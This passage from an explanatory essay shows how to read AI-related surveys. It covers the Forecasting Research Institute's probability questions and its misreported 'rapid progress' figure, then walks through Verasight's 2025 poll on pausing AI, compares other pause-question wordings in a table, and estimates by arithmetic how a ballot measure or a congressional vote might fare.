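There is little reason to treat either figure as the public's real estimate. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who means "very unlikely" tends to write 1 or 2, and anything smaller requires a decimal point. The list of examples pushed answers down, since several of its events were extremely rare. FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the study can't show which mattered more. People who had already settled on a probability should have been able to express it in either format,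 so most members of the public evidently hadn't settled on one. An FRI researcher has suggested that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, which is plausible, but the original study tested only the public.

Experts' answers can also mislead when a report misstates the question. In 2025, FRI asked its panel of AI experts about three scenarios for progress by 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid. FRI reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario, but the question asked what *percentage of the panel* would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

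The probability an expert gives an outcome can differ from the share of the panel she expects to choose it. Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 20 percent chance, and expects 80 percent of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 10 percent to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the vote for "rapid" is then 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10 = 24 percent, four points above her own estimate. The gap could be much larger if she expected her colleagues to vote differently. At least one participant said that he had misread the question.

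FRI defended the design because nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" without an agreed judge, and the panel fills that role with its later vote. It also noted that this was one of 18 questions, but it accepted the criticism of its summary and rewrote the sentences to match what it had asked. Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumed substantial progress, so anyone who expected less had no suitable answer. FRI replied that it had asked only for the *best* match, and agreed to say so when it reported the results. Asking experts directly for their own probabilities as well would have avoided most of these problems.

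### Reading a poll on an AI restriction

The following procedure uses Verasight's 2025 result, 67 percent for a temporary pause, as its example.

1. **Find the exact question.** Verasight asked about pausing AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks" until "stronger regulations are in place". A headline saying that Americans want to stop AI would be wrong on both counts.
2. **Classify it.** This is a precautionary question. It gives no information about whether people expect AI to do more good than harm.
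3. **Note the alternative, the cost and the "don't know" option.** The alternative was no pause, the question mentioned no cost, and 17 percent said they were not sure.
4. **Collect other wordings.** The table below has five.
5. **Report a range,** and say which alternative it applies to.
6. **Check salience.** Most Americans worried little about AI in early 2025, though concern has grown.
7. **Adjust for a campaign.** Nobody had yet spent money telling Verasight's respondents what a pause would cost.

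| Question | For | Against | No side | For, among those with a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 2025: temporary pause | 67% | 16% | 17% | 81% |
| Data for Progress, 2026: pause bill with a ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% | 7% | 73% |
| AIPI, 2026: ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% | 79% |
| YouGov, 2023: six-month pause, no arguments | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
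| Rethink Priorities, 2023: pause on some AI research | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |
| AIPI, 2026: the same ban, or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% | 24% |

Suppose a member of Congress must vote on a bill to pause the development of AI more powerful than today's, and an amendment would replace the pause with mandatory safety tests. Between 51 and 68 percent of Americans support a pause when the alternative is doing nothing, and about 21 percent prefer something like it to guardrails. She could vote for the amendment and be with the majority. If the amendment failed and the choice was a pause or nothing, the higher figures would apply, and a No vote would put her in the minority.

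She should also expect opponents to advertise against whatever she supports. If their advertisements cut support by 16 points, as the one McFadden and Lusk tested did, support for the pause would fall to between 35 and 52 percent. She can't learn much about her own voters from any of these polls. Verasight's 1,509 respondents, for example, average three or four per congressional district.

A forecaster might want the probability that a pause on a state ballot would pass. Three of the polls in the table give starting points for support, and the record of earlier measures shows how far it might fall. Each cell is the resulting share of the vote.

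| Starting point | Average fall (11) | As in California (22) | As in Washington (27) | As in Oregon (37) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 81% | 70% | 59% | 54% | 44% |
| YouGov, 72% | 61% | 50% | 45% | 35% |
| Rethink Priorities, 67% | 56% | 45% | 40% | 30% |

After an average fall, the pause passes from every starting point. About one measure in five in Jarvis's study fell by more than 20 points, so 80 percent is a reasonable estimate of its chance of passing in an ordinary campaign. After a fall like those for GM labels, it passes in two cases out of nine and ties in another, so its chance is perhaps 25 percent. If the chance of a well-funded opposition is 60 percent, the probability of passage is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 25 = 47 percent. If the chance of such opposition is 90 percent, which seems more realistic for a measure aimed at some of the richest companies in the world, the probability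 of passage is about 30 percent.

These inputs are rough because the polls are national and don't use ballot language, and the label campaigns were about food. But a forecaster who took the 67 percent at face value would have thought the measure nearly certain to pass.

Polls are much less useful for forecasting whether Congress will pass a law. Only a few percent of the bills introduced in Congress become law, whatever the public thinks of them, and a forecaster should start from that figure. In autumn 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced models for testing before release, an idea that most voters support in every poll. In August 2026, Knapp was still urging Congress to pass a framework of some kind. Polls are a better guide to which version of a bill could pass than to whether any will. A forecaster who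 arrives at a very small probability should write it as both 2 percent and 1 in 50, for example, and check that she believes both.
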